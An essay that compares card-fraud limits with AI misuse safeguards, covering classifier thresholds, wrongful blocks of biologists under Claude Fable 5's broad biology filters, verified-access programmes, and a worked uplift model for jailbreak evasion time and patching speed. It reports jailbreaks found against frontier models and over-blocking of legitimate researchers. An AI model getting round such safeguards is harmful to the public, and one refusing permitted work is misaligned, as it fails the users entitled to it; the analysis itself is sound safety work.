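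A company measures its fraud rate by value across all its online payments of the same type, including those where it used strong authentication. If the rate stays above the ceiling for two quarters in a row, the company has to stop using the exemption for that band until the rate comes down. A company with the average fraud rate on European cards in 2024, 0.033 per cent, could skip strong authentication only for payments of up to €250. That average includes payments in shops, where fraud is rarer, so a typical online rate is higher.

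These ceilings could change. The European Commission proposed a new payment services regulation in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The Commission's proposal again left the details of such exemptions to technical standards, which the European Banking Authority drafts, so the EU could revise the percentages without passing another law.

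Visa sets limits for merchants through a monitoring programme it introduced in 2025. Each month, it adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputed payments, counting only payments made without the physical card, and divides the total by the number of payments that went through. Visa initially classed a merchant as excessive if it had at least 1,500 such cases and a ratio of at least 2.2 per cent. It scheduled the ratio threshold to fall to 1.5 per cent in April 2026 in several regions, including the United States and Europe. Merchants above the limit face fees, and their banks may drop them.

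Visa's limit of 1.5 per cent is meant to restrain the few merchants that cause far more trouble than others, such as a game company that would otherwise accept almost any order. It applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 cases, which leaves out most small shops. The limit is clearly too loose to be an estimate of the best level of fraud for a typical shop. By number of payments, it is about a hundred times the average fraud rate on European cards, even though the two figures are not fully comparable. Visa also counts disputes that have nothing to do with fraud, and a single fraudulent payment can count twice if the cardholder both reports and disputes it.

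In the United States, the limit on debit card fees includes an allowance for fraud. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the card's issuer. Since 2011 the Federal Reserve has limited this fee, for issuers with at least $10 billion in assets, to 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the payment. The issuer may add one cent if it meets standards for preventing fraud. The maximum fee on a $50 purchase, including that cent, is 24.5 cents.

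The 0.05 per cent, or 5 basis points, is meant to cover fraud. The Federal Reserve based it on the median large issuer's fraud losses in 2009. An issuer that loses 8 basis points must cover the other 3 itself, while one that loses only 3 keeps the remaining 2. Every issuer therefore has a reason to reduce fraud, even though merchants pay for an average amount of it. If the Federal Reserve had let each issuer recover all its losses, careless issuers would have had no reason to improve.

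An allowance based on old losses needs updating. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed lowering it to 4 basis points and raising the extra amount for fraud prevention to 1.3 cents. In August 2025, in a case brought by a truck stop, a federal judge in North Dakota struck down the whole fee limit but left it in force while the Fed appealed.

### Who pays for fraud affects how much there is

A network can also reduce fraud without naming an acceptable rate, by changing who pays for it. American card networks did this in October 2015 to get shops to read the chips on cards, because thieves could quite easily copy the older magnetic stripes onto counterfeit cards. Until then, the issuer had usually borne the loss when somebody used a counterfeit card in a shop. Under the new rules, the shop bore the loss if the customer's card had a chip and the shop could not read it.

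Switching to chip cards cost both card issuers and shops money. Cooper and Zywicki cite estimates of about $2 for a chip card, compared with pennies for a magnetic-stripe card, and $500 to $1,000 for a new terminal. Many shops had so little fraud that a terminal would not have paid for itself.

Suppose a terminal costs $150 a year over its lifetime and stops all use of counterfeit cards. Without the terminal, a florist would have $40 of this fraud a year, and an electronics shop would have $2,000.

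| Rule | Who buys a terminal | Total cost of fraud and terminals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuers bear the fraud | Neither shop | $2,040 |
| Every shop must buy a terminal | Both shops | $300 |
| Shops without a terminal bear the fraud | The electronics shop | $190 |

Cooper and Zywicki prefer shifting liability over imposing a mandate because each shop knows more about its own fraud than a network or a regulator does, and will buy the terminal only if it saves more than it costs.

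They are less convinced by proposals to require a PIN as well as a chip. In the figures they cite, counterfeit cards caused 45 per cent of credit card fraud losses and lost or stolen cards only 9 per cent. A PIN mainly helps with lost and stolen cards, and typing it slows down every payment. They suspect that the large retailers campaigning for PINs mostly wanted lower debit fees. But the paper also reports counterfeit losses of 3.1 basis points on debit payments with a PIN and 5.4 on those with a signature. The two kinds of payment may differ in other ways, but this gap suggests PINs are more useful than they argue. The free-market Mercatus Center, which is not neutral in debates about regulation, paid for the research.

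The new rule reduced card fraud in American shops, but total card fraud still rose. In a Federal Reserve study, Gerdes, Greene and Liu estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Over the same year, fraud on remote payments, where a chip does not help, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some of that increase would have happened anyway as people shopped more online, but thieves also had a new reason to target remote payments.

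Britain has made banks liable for many scams in which victims send the money themselves. Since October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most of these victims, up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. A bank that gives a scammer an account now pays half of the refund, so it has much more reason to check its customers.

Liability might do the same for AI developers. In the card issuer example, making a company responsible for a quarter of fraud losses, when it previously bore none, would reduce fraud from $20 million to $5 million. Making it responsible for the rest would remove only another $3.75 million. If prevention works at all like this for AI, even partial liability could lead developers to spend much more on safeguards.

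Assigning liability would be much harder than it is for cards. After a disputed payment, the network can look up which shop took the card and whether it had a chip terminal. The victim of a cyberattack would have to find out that a model had helped the attacker, identify the model, and show that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without it.

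## The cost of blocking legitimate users

Making developers liable for misuse would push them to miss fewer harmful requests. The simplest way to do that is to block more requests of every kind, which also harms honest users. A toxicologist who loses an afternoon because a model won't discuss toxins has no process like a card chargeback for recovering the loss.

### Why stricter blocking catches more honest people

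A classifier in effect scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer sets a cut-off score above which the system blocks the request. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones, because some innocent requests score higher than some harmful ones. When Anthropic tightened its cyber classifier in June 2026, for example, it accepted that more harmless coding requests would trigger the classifier.

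A better classifier reduces the overlap. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The table gives invented figures for two classifiers, each at two cut-offs.

| Classifier and cut-off | Harmful requests missed | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked per harmful one caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old, lenient | 20 | 1,000 | 13 |
| Old, strict | 5 | 20,000 | 211 |
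| New, lenient | 5 | 3,000 | 32 |
| New, strict | 2 | 10,000 | 102 |

Tightening the old classifier cuts misses from 20 to 5 but blocks 20 times as many innocent requests. Switching from the tightened classifier to the new one lets the developer either keep misses at 5 and block 85 per cent fewer innocent requests, or reduce both kinds of error.

Most of the blocked requests are innocent at every setting, because so few requests are harmful to begin with. Let b be the share of all requests that are harmful (the base rate), m the miss rate and f the share of innocent requests that the classifier blocks. The chance that a blocked request is harmful is:

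b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

For the old classifier at its strict setting, b is 0.01 per cent, m is 5 per cent and f is 2 per cent, so only about 0.5 per cent of blocked requests are harmful. If a tenth of all requests were harmful, as might happen in a test set, about 84 per cent of the requests blocked by the same classifier would be harmful. A developer that judged its classifier on such a test would badly underestimate how many legitimate users it was blocking.

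The base rate also limits how a developer can respond to a blocked request. If it banned every account that triggered the classifier, it would mostly ban honest users. Repeated blocks are better evidence of misuse, but a working virologist would also be blocked often.

### When to block

The right cut-off depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of answering a harmful request, and C_fp the cost of blocking an innocent one. Answering costs p × C_miss on average, and blocking costs (1 − p) × C_fp. Blocking is cheaper when:

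p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fp

This rearranges to:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

The shop that accepted a $100 order only if the chance of fraud was below its profit margin was using the same rule.

Suppose a wrongful block costs $1 and a miss costs $10,000. The threshold for refusing is then a 1 in 10,001 chance of harm, so the developer should refuse a question even if 5,000 honest people ask it for every dangerous one. In the table, moving the old classifier from the lenient to the strict setting catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 19,000 more innocent ones. The extra blocks cost $19,000, and the extra catches prevent $150,000 of harm. If a miss cost only $1,000, the same change would prevent $15,000 of harm, and the lenient setting would be better.

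As a miss becomes more expensive, the threshold falls almost in proportion.

| Cost of a miss | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

No classifier can be that sure that any request is harmless. Attackers disguise their requests, so even a question about pancakes might have a 1 in 10 million chance of being part of something dangerous. Once a miss costs more than $10 million, the rule blocks that question too, which makes the model useless.

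C_miss should be the average cost of a harmful answer, though, and many harmful answers do no damage. If one in a million led to a $10 billion disaster and the rest did no damage, the average would be $10,000 again. If the rate were one in a thousand, the average would be $10 million. The rule gives very different results in the two cases, and nobody knows which rate is closer to correct.

### Wrongly declined payments

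A false decline, in which a bank refuses an honest payment, may lose the shop a sale and lead the cardholder to use another bank's card next time. There is much weaker evidence on how common false declines are than on how common fraud is. The European and American fraud statistics don't count them. Dhama points out that a declined payment never gets labelled as honest or fraudulent, so an issuer can't look them up. The record looks much the same whether an honest customer gave up or a thief moved on to another shop.

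A rough calculation suggests that false declines could easily outnumber the frauds that banks stop. About 15 in every 100,000 European card payments in 2024 were fraudulent. If banks had blocked half of all attempted frauds, they would have stopped another 15. If they had also declined one in 1,000 honest payments, they would have blocked about 100 honest payments along with those 15 frauds.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the seller's profit margin. If every payment is for $100, a phone shop with a 5 per cent margin loses $500 of profit on the honest customers and saves $1,425 worth of stock. A software company with a 90 per cent margin loses $9,000 of profit to save $150, so it would lose less money by letting the thieves through.

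A card issuer can estimate its false decline rate by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline and seeing how many prove fraudulent. The most it can lose is the value of those payments. An AI developer cannot safely run the same test on requests for help with dangerous pathogens. It can ask experts to read a sample of blocked requests, but they would be guessing about the ambiguous ones, which matter most.

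### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". A wider margin makes Anthropic more confident of catching harmful requests, and it gave Claude Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less dangerous, because a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do any harm.

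For biology, the margin at first covered almost the whole subject. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than software built specifically for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy and possibly for designing dangerous viruses.

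The broad classifier was also quick to build. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Mowshowitz defends the decision in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that in practice users would otherwise have got Opus every time instead of 5 per cent of the time. That is a good argument for a programmer who rarely mentions biology. Biologists gained little from the early release, but they were no worse off than if Anthropic had held the model back.

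A fallback, Anthropic's term for sending a request to a weaker model, costs the user less than a refusal. If a refusal costs $1 and a weaker answer costs 20 cents, the threshold for blocking falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Fallbacks therefore justify a wider margin, provided the weaker model cannot be used to do the same harm.

Anthropic's early data showed the safeguards triggering in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but the blocks fell unevenly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that developers use to compare models, fell from 93 to 56 per cent when the testers counted blocked questions as wrong. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the filters as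 almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model.

### The August update

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own testing. To do this, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

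People asking Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results or school biology now get far fewer fallbacks to another model, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which go to the newer Claude Opus 5 instead, so it is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If the mix of requests stayed about the same, those research topics made up at most 15 per cent of the original fallbacks, and two months later Anthropic was willing to answer the other 85 per cent or more. This is what one would expect from the base-rate formula for a very broad classifier.

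Anthropic said much less about misses. It checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. The 85 per cent figure could therefore reflect a better classifier, a looser threshold, or both. In the invented table, a developer could cut wrongful blocks from 20,000 to 3,000 by switching to the better classifier, with misses unchanged at 5, or by loosening the old one, with misses rising to somewhere between 5 and 20. Anthropic describes some of both, since the new classifier makes finer distinctions and the boundary has moved to let more through. A narrower margin also makes a weak jailbreak more likely to reach something harmful.

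Anthropic has described the 85 per cent in two ways. In August it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks across the company's products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The same announcement shows that changing the policy can also reduce wrongful blocks. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards, partly because the company had decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

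Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has sections on how much harmful cyber activity the classifiers cover and how well they resist attack, but its table of contents lists no equivalent for biology. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but a single miss rate on a private test set would reveal little, and OpenAI has published one for its own biology classifiers.

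Reports of actual misuse don't fill the gap. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. All but one of these operations involved only its less capable models. This is mildly encouraging, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and the new biology classifier was in place for less than a month of that period.

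### Where version 5.2 stands

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, still restricts professional biology work. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design go to Opus 5 instead, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable models for biology research. The classifiers also read files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block.

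Anthropic says biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it therefore charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model answers. This makes searching for a jailbreak slightly more expensive, but honest researchers pay the same charge when they are wrongly blocked.

The case for blocking also changes with each model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the new model's results in biology a modest improvement and agrees with Anthropic that it has not reached the company's next risk threshold. But if a more capable model makes each harmful request that gets through even slightly more harmful, a cut-off that was right for the old model is too lenient for the new one, and the developer has to improve the classifier or turn away more honest users.

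### Different limits for different people

Card issuers ease this trade-off by treating customers differently. A bank may approve a $2,000 television for someone who has bought electronics with the same card for ten years, but decline the same purchase on an account opened last week, because the chance of fraud is higher.

An AI developer can do the same if it knows who is asking. Suppose one in 1,000 anonymous people who ask a certain toxicology question means harm, compared with one in a million at verified laboratories. If a wrongful block costs $1 and answering someone who means harm costs $10,000, the developer should block the anonymous users and answer the laboratory staff. A wrongful block probably costs a laboratory more than $1. If it costs $100 in lost work, the developer should block laboratory staff only if more than about 1 per cent of those asking mean harm.

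Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted professionals use Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable, with biology safeguards designed for research and all other safeguards still in place. The first participants had joined by August 2026, when Anthropic was still limiting other biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models. By November it had "recently expanded" the programme, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has a similar tier, for which it asks organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses.

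These programmes exclude some legitimate users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but it admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A freelance toxicologist or a small public health laboratory in Kenya may have as good a reason to ask as a large American drug company, but less chance of getting an answer. Excluding them also harms the public if they are the first to see an outbreak.

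A less demanding approach is to infer trust from how an account behaves. Anthropic is working on using "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks for its Opus models. This could help people who have no institution to vouch for them, but an attacker could build up an account's good record before misusing it, as fraudsters do in a credit card bust-out.

Formal verification has its own weak points. An attacker may steal a scientist's login, bribe someone at an approved laboratory, or already work there. Verified accounts with more access are also more attractive to steal. Even a simple check can be hard to run at scale. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone.

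A developer can also lose track of the exceptions it makes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The contractors were presumably far less likely than strangers to mean harm, but even a tiny share of harmful conversations would matter among 133 million.

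Suppose a programme has 20,000 verified accounts and attackers take over one in 10,000 each year. Two attackers a year then get past the strictest classifier without a jailbreak. A developer cannot cap the loss on each account as a bank can, but it can unlock only the field each laboratory works in, so an account stolen from a toxicologist would not unlock answers about viruses.

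## From a failure rate to expected harm

Whether two such attackers a year are too many depends on what they can do with the answers. Many people who obtain a dangerous answer would still fail at the laboratory work, and a few would have succeeded without the model. To compare a failure rate with a limit on harm, a developer has to estimate how much extra harm the failures cause.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a way to get from a failure rate to expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, an imaginary developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and must show that the model adds less than some limit, T, to the harm expected each year. Clymer and colleagues take T as given and focus on how to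 tell whether a model is below it.

One way to measure a safeguard is by how much time attackers lose to it. An attacker who spends a month looking for jailbreaks has a month less to spend on the attack itself, and may give up.

### Measuring evasion in hours

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a plausible attack. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester spends and grades every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Testers can reword a request, split it into parts, use jailbreaks they find online and start with the easiest questions.

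Frequent bans would interrupt the search, so testers keep their accounts. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their total the time it would have taken to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team cannot try.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the testers. Someone who owns shares in the developer has a reason not to find a jailbreak that would delay a launch, so Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with no such stake and paying them bonuses for success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's results can change with its members, its instructions and the number of rounds.

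The tests produce a curve, E(r), that gives the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards on r requests. Timm and colleagues measured similar effort in dollars, but hours are more convenient here because the rest of the calculation uses time.

### The uplift model

The other inputs come from expert judgement and from tests of what the model can do:

- a is the number of attempts a year. An attempt means that a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.
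- f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- p_none(t) is the chance of success after time t without the assistant.
- p_pre(t) is the chance of success after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time when nothing blocks them.

The expected annual harm without the assistant is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success:

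R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

With the safeguarded assistant it is:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the difference, R_post − R_none. To find p_post, suppose an attacker needs r answers to reach a certain point. Without safeguards this takes r/Q. With safeguards it takes an additional E(r), so:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The paper's equation for R_none (equation 2) contains p_pre, the curve for an attacker who has the assistant. Under the paper's definitions it should be p_none, so this looks like a slip, but it would badly mislead anyone who copied the equation.

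### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each lasting 10 weeks, and a successful one kills 500 people. Each week of work adds 0.01 per cent to the chance of success without an assistant and 0.1 per cent with an unguarded one.

Without the assistant, each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, which leads to one successful attack every 50 years and 10 deaths a year on average. With the unguarded assistant, the average rises to 100 deaths a year, an uplift of 90.

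Suppose safeguards double the time needed, because attackers spend an hour on evasion for every hour of useful work. Ten weeks of effort then include only five weeks of useful work. Expected deaths fall to 50 a year and the uplift falls to 40. The equation as printed would subtract 100 deaths instead of 10, which would wrongly imply that the assistant saved 50 lives a year.

If attackers need k hours of evasion per hour of useful work, the uplift is:

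100 / (1 + k) − 10

| Hours of evasion per useful hour | Expected deaths a year | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 |
| 5.7 | 15 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 |

A developer can also start from the limit and work backwards. Setting the uplift equal to T gives k = 100 / (T + 10) − 1, so a limit of 5 expected deaths a year, equivalent to one extra successful attack per century, requires about 5.7 hours of evasion per useful hour. At 9 hours the uplift is zero. Beyond that the formula gives a negative uplift, but a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant.

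The 9 comes entirely from the assistant making each week of work ten times as productive, and doesn't depend on the number of attempts or deaths. If a successful attack killed 5,000 people instead of 500, the same limit of 5 would require 8.5 hours of evasion, still less than 9. This is useful because experts can only guess at attempts and deaths, while researchers can at least partly measure how much the assistant helps by comparing people who work with and without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates a similar ratio for cyberattacks, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. In its models, the best AI of the time raised the chance of success in all but two attack scenarios.

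Assuming a steady weekly chance of success is a simplification. If nobody could succeed with less than six weeks of useful work, doubling the time needed would stop every 10-week attempt, which would yield only five useful weeks, but someone willing to spend a year would still get 26. The model should therefore include the full distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and a few very persistent people could account for most of the risk.

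### Why patching speed matters

So far, the attacker has had to spend resources on every hour of useful work. A universal jailbreak changes this, because an attacker who finds one can keep using it until the developer patches it.

Davies reported that jailbreaking time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which matches the roughly 40-fold increase for biological misuse in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a 10-week attempt at 40 hours a week takes 400 hours, so spending 7 hours once on a jailbreak makes little difference.

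The imaginary developer therefore retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on new jailbreaks found through its own classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme. During testing, it also patches after every three answered requests, because its experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. If patching works, the attacker needs a new jailbreak each day.

The table applies this to the invented example, with eight hours of useful work between patches.

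| Time to find a jailbreak | Uplift if the first one keeps working | Uplift if each lasts one working day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 90 | 88 |
| 7 hours | 88 | 43 |
| 45 hours | 79 | 5 |

The 40-fold improvement prevents about two expected deaths a year without patching and about 45 with daily patching. To stay within the limit of 5, a developer needs jailbreaks to take about 45 hours to find if it patches daily, or about 227 hours if it patches weekly.

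Experts have broken recent models much faster than that. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Finding a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 that worked on a single exchange took hours, and extending it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent took days. Novices would usually be slower, unless someone shared a working jailbreak with them.

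A developer also can't patch a jailbreak it hasn't heard about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of their programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

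Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in better access for testers. The problem they describe is still relevant to the calculation. They want an independent body to collect reports and publish how long each developer takes to fix the reported problems. Until somebody publishes those times, outsiders can't tell which column of the table is closer to the truth.

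### How long a developer has to respond

Under the safety case, the red team keeps working after the model's release, and the developer keeps recalculating the risk. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, a placeholder for however long a real developer would need.

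The paper tests whether a one-month correction is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices begin attempts at random times, and those who are partway through when the jailbreak appears keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded pace. With the paper's example parameters, the annual rate of harm takes three months to cross the limit, which leaves time for the correction.

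That delay depends heavily on the parameters. Suppose, in the invented example, that the safeguards had cut the uplift to zero before the jailbreak appeared, and that any success comes at the end of a 10-week attempt. The annual rate of extra deaths would then rise by nine each week and pass the limit of five in about four days.

A complete failure that lasts a month adds 7.5 expected deaths (a twelfth of 90), including those from attacks prepared during the failure and carried out later. That exceeds the limit for a whole year. Even a developer with otherwise perfect safeguards would reach the limit after about 20 days of complete failure in a year.

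The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives a rough idea of real correction times. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The repair and the negotiations with the government took 19 days. Cutting off access removed the risk from the technique almost immediately, but it also took the model away from every other user.

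It is unclear whether the technique provided any uplift. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the uplift was close to zero. CNAS described the severity as contested while Fable 5 was still offline.

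Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its draft severity scale also lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if no quick fix exists. This fits the calculation above, in which a failure that lasts twice as long does twice the harm.

Central banks work far more slowly. Canada's first polymer note came seven years after counterfeiting peaked, and older, weaker notes stay in circulation for years after a redesign. A central bank can tolerate this delay because a fake note costs its holder no more than the face value. An AI developer can update a model on its own servers for every user at once, but it cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

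### Assumptions that real attackers may break

Clymer and colleagues write that some of the model's assumptions are false, though a developer can choose inputs that tend to overstate the risk. One false assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same with or without the assistant, when an easier crime might attract more people. If the assistant raised attempts from 20 to 40 a year, one hour of evasion per useful hour would leave an uplift of 90 deaths instead of 40. Nine hours would leave an uplift of 10 deaths instead of zero, all from the extra attempts.

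The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers could ask the assistant only the questions it answers easily and look up the rest. They would then lose less time than the red team did on the full set of requests.

The estimate for daily patching is particularly sensitive to the assumption that a novice can use only a few answers a day. Somebody who finds a jailbreak could ask 200 questions before the next patch and spend the following two months reading the answers. That would move the uplift from the right-hand column of the patching table towards the middle one. Clymer and colleagues say that the daily number should be an upper bound for the whole attack, but this bound is hard to set when an attacker can save answers to use later.

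Attempts are also assumed to be independent. If attackers share a jailbreak, several could succeed in the same year, so some years would be much worse than the average.

The simulation's assumption that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unguarded one has better support. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The most capable model, Opus 4.6, lost very little ability under nearly all the attacks when allowed to think at length. Losses were larger on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and in a preliminary test of the models as agents. A developer would be taking a risk if it counted on jailbreaks to make its model less useful.

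### What counts as "without the assistant"

Another difficulty is that the comparison changes as other companies release better models. Anthropic's severity scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

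This is reasonable for a single flaw that everyone can now look up, but more troubling for a whole class of attack. Suppose rival models raise the weekly chance of success without this developer's assistant from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. Expected deaths without the assistant then rise from 10 to 50 a year. The developer can now meet its limit of 5 added deaths with only about 50 minutes of evasion per useful hour, down from 5.7 hours, while total expected deaths rise from 15 to 55. Each company could truthfully report a small uplift while the world became much more dangerous. A regulator would need to watch the total as well as each company's contribution to it.

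The model can also account for protection outside the AI system. If faster medical care halved the deaths from a successful attack, the uplift with one hour of evasion would fall from 40 to 20, and the evasion time needed to meet the limit of 5 would fall from 5.7 hours to 4.

### Attacks that are over too quickly

A correction period is useful only if the attack takes longer than the correction. Clymer and colleagues mostly consider harms that need days or weeks of interaction with the model. They leave faster harms as an open question and say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious damage.

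Some cyberattacks could fall into that group. An attacker who already has access to a company's network might need only one working exploit, and could use it the same afternoon. The attacker then has to evade the safeguards only until one attempt succeeds, and even a patch within 24 hours comes too late. Anthropic's severity scale allows for this by letting a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, raise the rating even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. For such harms, a developer would need to prevent the first harmful answer, restrict the capability to verified users, or help potential victims fix their software first.

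The safety case also covers only novices, so it requires the developer to show that the model's help to anyone else could not push risk above the limit. This is harder to show for newer models, and Anthropic cited concern about well-resourced attackers as a reason for Fable 5's broad biology blocks.

### Putting numbers into the model

Few organisations seem to have got far with this kind of estimate. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring how to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one of several paths, and developers would have to adapt it.

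*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same structure to compare AI companies' risk limits. It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. Its version allows AI to change all three factors, although its main cyber calculations hold the harm per success fixed.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other numbers are their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any figure. They represent safeguards and access rules with a single multiplier on harm, which they say is the part of the model with the weakest evidence. The red-team curves in the safety case are an attempt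 to measure this multiplier.

Those curves depend on accurate grading of the answers. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested whether automated judges could identify the risky content left in a biology assistant's answers after safeguards had intervened. In a test with 7,200 judgements, no judge met the standards set in advance. Mahato concludes that the study's refusal data do not support a claim of reduced biological risk.

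The chance of success without the assistant is often missing too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Without this comparison, a developer can't calculate uplift, however carefully it tests its safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Pessimistic inputs partly address this uncertainty, but the model multiplies them together. Doubling the number of attempts, the deaths per success and both weekly chances of success would raise the estimated uplift eightfold, from 40 to 320, and might lead a developer to block much harmless work.

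A range shows the uncertainty better than a single pessimistic figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a distribution for each input, then draws from those distributions many times to get a range of possible harm. In the invented example, suppose experts could only narrow the inputs to between 5 and 80 attempts a year and between 50 and 5,000 deaths per success. With one hour of evasion per useful hour, the uplift could be anywhere from 1 to 1,600 deaths a year. The evasion needed to meet the limit of 5 deaths a year varies much less, from zero to 8.9 hours per useful hour. A developer that couldn't narrow the range would have to aim for close to 9 hours and focus its research on checking that the assistant makes attackers no more than ten times as productive.

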